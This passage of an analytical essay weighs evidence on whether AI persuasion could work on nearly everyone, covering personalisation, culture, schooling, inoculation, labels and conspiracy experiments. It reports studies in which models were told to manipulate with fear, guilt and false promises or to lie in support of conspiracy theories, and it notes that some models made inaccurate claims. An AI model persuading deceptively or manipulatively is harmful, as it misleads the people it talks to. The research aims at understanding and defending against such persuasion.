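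A moderator doesn't explain much of the difference between individuals either. Suppose the average effect is 10 points, individual responses have a standard deviation of 15, and a trait splits people into two equal halves with average effects of 8 and 12. The trait explains 2²/15², or less than 2 per cent, of the variance between individuals.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. It found practically no difference between the two on average. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, so this average is weak evidence about the models that later beat the debaters. The meta-analysis also reported substantial heterogeneity, with about 76 per cent of the variation in results between studies reflecting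 real differences rather than chance.

That figure describes differences between studies, which used different models, topics and kinds of message. It could be just as high if all the participants in each study had responded identically. Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the format nor the topic accounted for the differences on its own. A combined analysis appeared to account for most of them, but it estimated five effects from only twelve results, and they warn that it may fit the data too closely to be trusted. They did not test any trait of the people receiving the messages. So the meta-analysis is not evidence about whether people respond alike or differently.

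### What small gains from personalisation mean

Testing personalised persuasion is another way to look for differences between people. If people respond to different things, a persuader who knows something about each of them should do better than one who doesn't.

Research on marketing, political communication and health promotion has found that fitting a message to somebody's personality, values or motivation can make it more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can produce such messages from very little information about the person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports the only trial in the meta-analysis that personalised an AI's messages. The trial tested GPT-4 in political conversations with and without personalisation, with 300 participants in each comparison. It is one of the studies in which AI did at least as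 well as people.

In much larger experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. They tried three methods: giving models the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it, training models on conversations labelled with nine further facts such as age and party, and using the same information to predict which reply would work best. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Having models concentrate on information added about five times that average.

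Sample size may explain part of the disagreement between small and large trials. Suppose a trial gives 300 people a personalised conversation and another 300 an ordinary one, and opinions change with a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed gain from personalisation would have to reach about 3.2 points to be statistically significant. The trial would almost always miss a true gain of 0.43 points, and when it did detect one, it would overstate it at least sevenfold. Small and large trials may also be measuring different things. Matching an advert's tone to somebody's personality could work well for a phone but badly for a tax policy, where people want to know the facts.

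The more interesting question is what we can infer about people from a small gain. Suppose there are three equally common types of person and three messages, each of which moves one type by 15 points and has no effect on the other two.

| What the persuader does | Share of people moved | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts one message to everyone | one third | 5 points |
| Guesses each person's type, correctly 36 per cent of the time | 36 per cent | 5.4 points |
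| Knows each person's type | everyone | 15 points |
| Tries all three messages on each person in conversation | everyone | 15 points |

In this population no message transfers from one type to another, so the fourth premise is false. Yet a persuader who guesses people's types from their age and party gains only 0.4 points over a broadcast, about the same as the gain in the 2025 experiments, because the guesses are right 36 per cent of the time and blind guesses would be right a third of the time. A small gain from personalisation can therefore mean either that people are alike, so there is nothing to tailor to, or that they differ greatly but nine facts about a person are a poor guide to what will persuade them.

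The last row suggests another reading, in which the persuader moves everyone without knowing anything about them in advance, by continuing until something works. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation may be doing this without any instruction to personalise, which is the second of the three explanations for why many claims persuade. Even the "unpersonalised" conversations in the 2025 experiments did not give everyone the same message, because the model could read each person's replies and respond to them. If the conversation is already tailored in this way, a profile of the person adds little.

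This means the monoculture argument's conclusion could hold even if its premise is false. A population as diverse as the three types could still be highly vulnerable to a patient persuader, who would need a longer conversation with each person. The 2023 post on LessWrong predicted something similar for platforms that keep trying options on each user.

The real differences between people are probably smaller than in the table, though, where a conversation is three times as effective as a broadcast. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were only 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message for one model and 52 per cent for another. Suppose instead that each message moves its own type by 15 points and the other two by 7.5. A broadcast then moves people 10 points on average and a conversation that tries every message moves them 15. That is an advantage of 50 per cent,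 close to the measured figures. Part of the measured advantage must also come from the conversations being longer, so the types would be even more alike than in this example.

This estimate assumes that conversations find the message that suits each person and that there are only three types of people. If AI systems are still bad at finding the right argument for each listener, people could differ more than the comparison suggests, and better systems would widen the gap between conversation and broadcast. Researchers could test whether people come in types by giving the same people several fixed messages on different issues, using some of the issues to learn which kind of message works on whom, and checking the predictions on the rest. If the best kind of message for a person on one issue is also the best for them on others, people do come in types. If the predictions do no better than picking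 the message that works best on average, the types are either weak or change too much for a persuader to use.

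## Whether culture and language limit AI persuasion

Nearly all participants in the AI persuasion experiments described so far were British or American. An argument that works on both Democrats and Republicans could still fail in Poland or India, where people trust different institutions, argue about different policies and mostly speak other languages. The fourth premise can support a conclusion about humanity only if a technique transfers between countries as well as between people in the same country.

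A persuasive technique may work across cultures even when a particular message does not. A speech about the tax on British private schools is unlikely to persuade people in Bihar, but only because the message is local. Its technique, such as giving many specific facts in a short time, might work anywhere with local facts. A human campaigner has to hire people who know the country to supply those facts, whereas an AI system may already know enough.

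### A study in Britain, the United States and India

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants from Britain, the United States and India. The lead researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model. Each participant dealt with one subject, and first either rated a public policy from 0 to 100, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred.

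About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In about half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.

Afterwards the participants gave their opinions again and could act on them by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up some of their bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The money seemed real to them, although the researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements and told them so at the end.

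The table, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows how many people switched from the opposite side to the one that the cards or the AI favoured.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked to AI with a hidden goal | Talked to AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Even within the same three countries, the AI's advantage over the cards differed by subject. It was far better at changing people's minds about investments, but when it was not instructed to manipulate, it was no better on supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model dull, since participants found it repetitive and less helpful there. The supplement cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

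Instructing the model to manipulate people in the policy conversations raised the share of replies containing a manipulative method from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the model did not change significantly more minds or win more signatures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs, and blaming an outside group with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

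### What the comparison between countries measured

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another. They compared India with Britain and with the United States on four outcomes in each of three subjects, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Britain and the United States were more alike. The paper reports no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons between them, but its appendix lists only 12 comparisons, 7 of which showed no significant difference.

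The 22 out of 24 result does not show that culture protects people from AI persuasion, or changes how AI affects them, because the tests did not compare the AI's effect between countries. The researchers pooled everyone from each country, including those who had only read cards, and compared how many people had changed their opinion, signed or paid. The result mixes the AI's effect with what people in each country tend to do anyway.

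Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of the participants in each country read cards, two-thirds talk to the AI, and the researchers count how many sign a petition.

| Country | Signed after cards | Signed after AI | Effect of AI | Signed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 40% |
| B | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 60% |
| C | 40% | 40% | none | 40% |

A test on the overall figures would find a large difference between A and B, although the AI is equally persuasive in both. It would find no difference between A and C, although the AI has no effect in C. Such a test can therefore find a false cultural difference or miss a real one.

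The materials also differed. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and facial recognition. British participants also discussed facial recognition, along with private schools and high-speed rail. The Indian funds were described as gaining more in a good year and losing more in a bad one than the others. British and American participants read that they could lose half of the bonus they invested, while Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of it.

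The comparisons between Britain and the United States suggest that differences in topic matter. The funds were the same in both countries, and apparently the supplements were too. On those subjects, the results differed between the countries in only two of eight comparisons, both about money. On policy, where two of the three topics were different, the results differed in three of four. Some topics were probably easier to argue about than others, since British and American cultures are unlikely to diverge over railways and broadcasting but not over investments.

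Materials cannot explain every difference, since India appears to have had the same supplements and still differed from both other countries on all four outcomes. Indian participants were more likely to commit to some action on policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. If the AI had won those commitments by convincing people, beliefs and actions would probably have risen together. Perhaps Indian participants were readier to sign or give when a researcher asked, whatever they had read. But in the British petition experiments, the techniques that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the AI may still have affected Indian participants' actions more than their beliefs.

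Comparing the people in India who read cards with those who talked to the AI could settle this. If the card readers made nearly as many commitments, the high rate there is a local habit. But the appendices report this comparison only for the three countries combined. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would let others make the comparison for each country.

Even then, some of the answers would be imprecise. Across all three countries, talking to the AI raised petition signing by about 6 percentage points. The policy study had about 1,000 Indian and 1,200 British participants, so the difference between the two countries' effects would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points. If the AI had no effect on signing in India and twice the average effect in Britain, the comparison would often miss the difference. The comparison for investments would be more informative,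 because the AI's effect on people changing sides was about 28 points and the margin of error would be about 13.

India differed significantly in every comparison except two, both with Britain, which measured how often people changed sides on policy and on investments. The other four comparisons of people changing sides gave much weaker evidence of a difference than those of strengthened beliefs, signatures or money. Changing sides is also the outcome closest to what an attacker would want, since it means accepting something one had rejected. So the countries look most alike on the outcome that matters most to the monoculture argument, although here, as with the rest of the evidence, similar overall rates don't guarantee similar effects.

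### Three elections

A better comparison comes from national elections, where Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured the AI's effect within each country. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* describes the design. In late 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a model randomly assigned to support one of them. The model was told to be respectful and rely on facts, and it had information about which candidate the person preferred. The team repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election, and with more than 2,100 Poles in the two weeks before the presidential election that May.

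In the United States, the model that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland, reaching up to 10 points among people who supported the other side, according to an AFP report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. David Rand, the study's senior author, told AFP that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States.

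Lin and colleagues concluded that their results "unambiguously demonstrate" that conversations with AI can change voters' attitudes in countries with different electoral systems (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). But in each country about nine in ten voters or more kept their stated choice, so this is far from a technique that works on nearly everyone. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in an ordinary campaign could be larger or smaller.

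The gap between the United States and the other two countries could be cultural, but a simpler explanation is that Americans had already made up their minds. Trump was the Republican candidate for the third time in a row, while Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberals for less than two months when the country voted. People who have spent eight years forming an opinion of a politician probably won't hear much new in a short chat. This explanation fits Poland less well, because Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two candidates in the experiment, had also run for president in 2020.

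If American culture made people hard to persuade, Americans should be hard to persuade about other subjects too. But in Akbulut and colleagues' study, they were more likely than the British to strengthen their beliefs about policy, although that comparison has the problems already described. Lin and colleagues' own work offers a better test. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, they ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few people there are likely to have had opinions about psychedelics as fixed as their opinions about Trump. Since the voters on both questions were American, a much larger effect on the ballot proposal than on the presidential candidates would favour fixed opinions over culture as the explanation.

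### Facts and social pressure

The elections also show that citing facts and data was the part of the technique that transferred. When the researchers stopped the model from doing this, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland, which would reduce a 10-point shift to about 2. This matches the British experiments, in which focusing on information was the best strategy for changing opinions. People in at least three countries seem to respond to information, which gives some support to the fourth premise.

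But responding to relevant facts is a vulnerability only when the facts are false or chosen to mislead, and some of these were false. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate. This is a flaw in the AI systems, whatever one concludes about the voters. Rand thought it was probably because the models reproduce inaccuracies in the online text they learned from.

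Factual arguments should also work more consistently across cultures than other kinds of persuasion. Polish voters want to know what a candidate did in office for much the same reasons as Canadians do. Social pressure, however, works only on people who care what the group in question thinks, and the groups that matter differ between Poland and Canada. According to Czarnek, the models rarely used social pressure, anger, testimonials or direct appeals to vote. The election study therefore provides little evidence about the techniques that culture is most likely to limit.

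Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use guilt, fear and pressure to conform, so in principle their data could show whether a guilt appeal that fails in the UK works in India. They do not report whether the links between particular techniques and changes in belief vary by country. If the links vary, someone who found the most effective manipulative technique by testing on Americans would have to repeat the testing in other countries.

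### A chatbot from a rival country

People may also resist an AI system because of which country it comes from. If Americans discounted whatever a Chinese chatbot told them, national loyalty would work as a defence, and no single system could persuade people in every country. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, tested this in April 2026 with 403 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant debated for three rounds with a chatbot that the researchers introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", made by an American company, or "ZhengheAI", made by a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. The topic was either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's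 opinion.

Before the conversation, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions somewhat less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they thought it just as competent. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the chatbot, opinions moved from about 25 to 36 on average, and the label made no significant difference to this shift. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these came in almost equal proportions from the two groups. The participants had noticed the label, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not remember the chatbot's name and country afterwards.

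The study can rule out a large effect of the label but not a small one. Liu and colleagues tested for a difference of at least 0.28 standard deviations, roughly 5 points or half of the whole shift. If an American label added 2 or 3 points, the effect would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

The measured shift is probably larger than the chatbot's actual effect, because no control group went without a conversation. Everyone started on the opposite side from the chatbot, and people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. This affects the comparison between the two labels much less, since it would happen equally in both groups.

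People high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to recognise it, did change their opinions less. But they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one, and the trait accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in opinion change.

Liu and colleagues conclude that labels showing where an AI system comes from may offer weak protection against foreign influence. That seems right for a system that argues the way local people do. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the same kind of English, with the same background knowledge, under both names. A system built for Chinese users might choose examples or take positions that sound foreign to Americans, and the experiment doesn't show how they would react. Because it tested only Americans, it is evidence that the apparent source of a message matters little, but not that people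 in different countries respond alike.

### Language

People can't be persuaded by an argument they don't understand, so for most of history language differences made persuasion across borders expensive. Somebody who wanted to reach both Poles and Tamils needed translators, and usually local writers as well. Software diversity works similarly, protecting computers only if each variant requires extra work from the attacker. A model that speaks both Polish and Tamil removes most of the extra work of reaching both groups. Language may now give the least protection to groups that were once too small for anyone to bother persuading.

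Some techniques should survive translation better than others. When researchers asked people in 19 countries and 13 languages the original prospect theory questions, framing and most of the other effects replicated. Those effects depend on whether a choice is described as a gain or a loss, which every language can express. A slogan that works because it rhymes or echoes a hymn everyone learned at school would have to be reinvented in each language. If the powerful technique people worry about turned out to be a particular string of words, language differences would protect most of the world from it.

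A model also needs more than fluency. If models persuade mainly through facts, their persuasiveness should depend on how much information they have about local politics, and their training data will contain far less about a mayoral election in Malawi than about one in New York. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote the commentary on the election study, warn that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model with little information about a place may persuade less there, or it may invent claims. In the second case, the model's ignorance would do little to protect the audience, because British participants were bad at noticing which conversations contained false claims.

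None of these experiments isolates the effect of language. Akbulut and colleagues gave their Indian participants materials in English, so their study probably covers only Indians who read English well, and a difference between its Indian and British results is not evidence about persuasion in Hindi or Tamil. The Polish election experiment presumably took place in Polish. If so, the similar effects in Canada and Poland are the best evidence here that a change of language need not weaken AI persuasion, though there is a great deal of Polish text online. A stricter test would recruit people fluent in both Hindi and English and randomly assign them to discuss the same policy in one or the other. Culture and topic would then be the same in both groups, and only the language and the model's skill in it would differ.

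The evidence has large gaps. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier work relied mainly on American and British samples, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), is typical in covering only controversial issues in the United States. None of the AI persuasion experiments described in this section included anyone in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or East Asia. The samples also leave out many people within the countries they cover. The election study and the study with Indian participants both recruited through online work platforms, whose users can read, have internet access and are used to following instructions on a screen. An Indian who works on such a platform may have more in common with an American who does the same than with a farmer in her own state.

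The conversations were also all in writing. The people least like the participants tend to be the least likely to type messages to a chatbot, which protects them for now. That protection would disappear if the same systems spoke to them by phone in their own language.

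## Whether education and training protect people

People differ in schooling as well as in language and culture, and many hope that education protects against manipulation. That hope combines two claims. The first is that schooling makes people different enough that the same attack fails on many of them. The second is that schooling makes everyone who receives it harder to manipulate, as a patch protects every computer that installs it.

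Suppose a manipulative message moves everyone by 10 points. If universal schooling cut that to 5 points for everyone, people would be better protected but just as alike, and one message would still work on all of them. If schooling instead made a third of people immune, the message would no longer work on everyone, but it would still move the other two-thirds by 10 points.

### Intelligence

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. They told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. They told another group that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51 per cent thought Germany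 should ban it. The danger figure given to both groups was the Ford's real one. Participants of above-median intelligence were as biased as the rest.

According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several other classic biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), are largely independent of intelligence among university students, as long as each participant sees only one version of the question.

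Intelligence does help when the instructions tell people to set their beliefs aside. In one such task, participants have to suppose that everything people smoke is good for them and that people smoke cigarettes, and then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for them. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at recognizing this even though the conclusion is absurd. They seem able to resist bias, but only when something alerts them to the need for it, and a persuader has no reason to alert them.

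"Independent of intelligence" is probably too strong for the general population. Students differ less in intelligence than the general population does, which makes a link harder to see. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) points out that tests of rationality correlate positively with tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

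Myside bias is also hard to use in an attack on everyone at once, because it pulls people in opposite directions. Americans are more likely to believe false news stories that criticise the party they oppose, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. A persuader who relies on this bias has to tell each side a different story.

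Repetition is a better candidate for a shared flaw, because it makes the same claim more believable to people on both sides. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, looked for people whom repetition does not affect. In one of their seven studies, 207 students took a short intelligence test and then read 20 trivia statements, half of them false. Five to seven days later, they judged 64 per cent of the statements they had already read to be true, compared with 42 per cent of new ones. Repetition raised belief in all seven studies (2,196 participants), and neither intelligence nor a habit of analytical thinking consistently changed the size of the effect. The effect was much smaller for political headlines than for trivia.

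This doesn't prove that everyone is equally susceptible. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) measured the truth effect in the same people twice, about a week apart, and found that a person's first score barely predicted the second. With a measure that noisy, researchers could miss real differences between people. Calio and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of eight data sets that found repetition raises belief in most people but lowers it in some.

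People may well differ in how much repetition sways them, but intelligence explains little of the difference, even allowing for the noise. Three of the seven studies measured intelligence, in 606 people altogether, so a correlation much above 0.1 would probably have shown up. Individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that someone one standard deviation more intelligent was about 3 points less affected, compared with an average effect of 16 points in those studies.

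### Schooling

The largest body of evidence on schooling itself concerns false news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. They were right 68 per cent of the time. An accuracy score combines how well people tell true headlines from false ones with how ready they are to call any headline true, and the paper separated the two.

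Education had no credible effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. It made people slightly more likely to believe headlines in general, so better-educated people judged true headlines a little more accurately and false ones a little less accurately. Analytical thinking, measured with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, had a strong effect on the ability to tell them apart.

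The analysis may understate the effect of schooling because it estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. If school helps by teaching people to think analytically, the benefit would show up as an effect of analytical thinking, and education would seem to do nothing. Separating the two would take a study that follows people through school, or one that compares people whom a change in the law kept in school longer with people it didn't affect.

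The results from other countries are similar. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* used surveys in Ireland, Mexico, Spain, Britain and the United States and found no significant link between education and belief in false claims in any of the five. In the pooled data, better-educated people were very slightly more susceptible. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review of research on health claims, found that the role of education varied with the claim and the setting, and that no demographic group was consistently at high risk.

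Headlines are short, and AI persuasion usually takes the form of a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI system that argued either for or against it. They then searched many traits at once to find out who moved most. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of conversation was about 17 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39 points in the quarter who were easiest.

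Better-educated participants were harder to persuade by 1.6 points, but with so many traits tested, that difference could easily be chance. Trust in AI mattered more, with the gap growing by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Politics, religion, race and age made no reliable difference.

People differed a good deal, and schooling explained a small part of the difference. Even the most resistant quarter shifted their views on average, though some people in it may not have.

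### Fifteen minutes as a language model

General schooling may not work as a patch, because a patch fixes a particular flaw. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes specifically about AI systems, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first guess the next word in a sentence, as a model does when learning from text. They then imitate sample answers, and finally try to pick which of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. A score shows how well they are learning. Some of the examples are about persuasion. For instance, players choose weight-loss messages that appeal to logic or to the speaker's credibility, and see how models use emotion and personal details.

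In December 2025, 274 Americans either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third helped book hotels while promoting some as "featured". The tutorial cut the odds of going along with the agent by 42 per cent.

A 42 per cent cut in the odds of paying reduces the number of people who pay by less than 42 per cent. In the group that watched the video, 32.4 per cent of people paid the agent that tried to get money by any means, so the odds of paying were 0.324/0.676, or 0.48. If the tutorial worked equally well against that agent, the odds would fall to 0.28, which corresponds to 22 per cent of people paying. The tutorial would then have stopped about a third of the people who would otherwise have paid.

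Even that estimate is rough, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and the data are consistent with a cut in the odds of anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent. Fan and colleagues had also told participants that no real money would leave their accounts.

Fan and colleagues could not find out why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict whom the agents persuaded. Trust in AI didn't predict it either, and trust had fallen by about the same amount in both groups. The examples of persuasion may have given the warning that clever people need before they use their reasoning against a bias. But they tested only the complete tutorial, so nobody knows whether a version without those examples would work. Education level again made no detectable difference to whether the agents persuaded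 people.

The tutorial also made people less likely to go along with the charity and the hotel agent, which were doing nothing wrong. Fan and colleagues did find some signs of better judgement. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than the video group (72 dollars against 63) and less to the agent that was trying to get money by any means (43 against 61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused, so they are weak evidence that it taught people to tell a good request from a bad one.

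### Inoculation

Psychologists have more experience with a related method called inoculation, in which people see a brief example of a manipulation technique and an explanation of how it works, so that they will recognise it when someone uses it on them. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* covers techniques including emotional language, such as a headline about terrible care with the worst words in capitals, and false dichotomies, such as a supposed choice between improving schools and dealing with crime. A lesson about false dichotomies could protect against a claim that nobody has made yet, much as fixing a shared component protects every program that uses it.

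The main weakness of training is that people forget it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the benefit of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders designed to strengthen memory helped. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game wore off within two months, but lasted for three months if the researchers kept testing the players in between.

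If a lesson protects people for one month and everyone takes it once a year, at different times, only about one person in twelve is protected at any moment. Monthly lessons would protect everyone, but few people would keep taking them. Fan and colleagues tested their participants straight after the tutorial, so their study doesn't show whether its benefit lasts a day or a month.

Little is known about whether inoculation works equally well in different countries. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of the research, notes that most studies took place online in Western countries and calls for tests in Eastern ones. The evidence on AI persuasion has the same gap, so both inoculation and AI persuasion are unproven in much of the world.

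### Labels

Labeling a message as AI-written would be a much easier way to alert people than teaching them, and the European Union's AI Act requires such labels on some content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policies that do not divide the parties much, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

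Support for the policies moved by 9.74 points on average, and 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. The AI label changed the size of the shift by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points, so it could have removed at most a fifth of the effect.

Gallegos and colleagues also found that education did not change the effect of the label. They did not show that the messages persuaded people with more and less schooling equally, so the study is not evidence that education fails to protect against AI persuasion.

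Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so readers whom the label prompted to check the claims would have found nothing wrong. The experiment shows that people don't reject a sound argument because a machine wrote it, and most of them would probably endorse that on reflection. A label might matter more on a message full of falsehoods, at least for readers who checked it.

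Labels did work on pictures in the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, where warning people about an AI-generated image reduced belief in what it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference makes sense because an argument can be just as good whether a person or an AI system wrote it, but a photograph is evidence mainly if a camera took it, so a viewer who learns that an AI system made it loses the reason to believe it.

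### Defences that transfer

If minds are alike enough for one manipulation to work on nearly everyone, a correction or lesson that works on some people should also work on most others, so defenders would have to discover each remedy only once. This is a serious objection to the usual conclusion of the monoculture argument, that sameness helps only the attacker.

The experiments on conspiracy theories support the objection. Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The misled participants then learned of the deception and had a second conversation, in which the model rebutted its false claims.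 Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in a later experiment was 49 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. This rose to 99 per cent after the first conversation and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

Corrections also reversed the effect when Costello and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o and, later, newer models. Participants named many different theories, so the method worked on more than one subject, although the AI had to find new facts for each. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, which suggests that people who are easier for an AI to mislead are also easier for it to correct.

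The method can also work on theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, run in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, already held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to an AI system that argued against those views reduced belief more than reading a fact sheet or discussing something irrelevant with the AI. In some analyses, but not all, participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

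These corrections were made under unusually good conditions. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, they came immediately after the lies, from a system with access to the first conversation, and reached study participants who had just learned that the AI had misled them. Outside an experiment, a misled person may never find out. The evidence for transfer has the same limits for lies and corrections, since all the participants were American and the results are averages. Those averages could hide people whom no lie would persuade, as well as people whom no correction would reach.

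The intervention most like a software patch in these experiments changed the AI system instead of the people. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the amount it raised belief in conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model looked for accurate facts and ended up not arguing for the theory at all. In the others, it still persuaded people somewhat by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

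A developer can install such a change for all its users at once, but it protects them only from that developer's model. An attacker would use another model that complies. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.

### Why people are hard to patch

People's defences cannot be updated overnight like software. If everyone on Earth took a 15-minute tutorial, it would use about 2 billion hours, or more than a million working years, and they would have to repeat it whenever the effect wore off. The people who volunteer for training are also probably the wary ones, who need it least.

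Forgetting does not always favour the attacker, because persuasion also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. But a fraudster needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone, and a campaign needs voters to stay persuaded only until election day. In such cases people have to remember their training at a moment the attacker chooses.

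Training can also make people distrust true claims. Sultan and colleagues cite research in which an intervention seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation but had instead made them more likely to call any news false. Suppose a woman sees 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false. Before training, she accepts 70 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. After training, she accepts 50 per cent and 15 per cent. A test that used only false claims would show that her mistakes had halved. But she is no better at telling true from false by the measure Sultan and colleagues use. On average, she now believes 1.5 fewer falsehoods and 18 fewer truths.

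The corrections in the conspiracy experiments also left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. That scepticism was nearly always right, because an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories false and only 2 per cent true. Exposing bad arguments did not always discredit the conclusion either. When the AI had argued against a conspiracy and a correction followed, people's belief in the conspiracy stayed down.

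Whether more suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. For the woman in the example, it does more harm than good if she is deciding how to vote or whether to have her children vaccinated. But if she approves payments at a firm like Arup, which lost millions to a faked video call, her employer may want her to reject half of the genuine requests until someone has checked them.

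## How AI persuasion reaches whole populations

Lessons and warnings help people only if they arrive before the manipulation. The fifth premise of the monoculture argument is that an attacker can reach most people before defences adapt. Computer worms have spread that quickly. Persuasion has been much slower because it needs attention, time and a willing listener, but an AI system that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week might have all three.

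### A worm and a conversation

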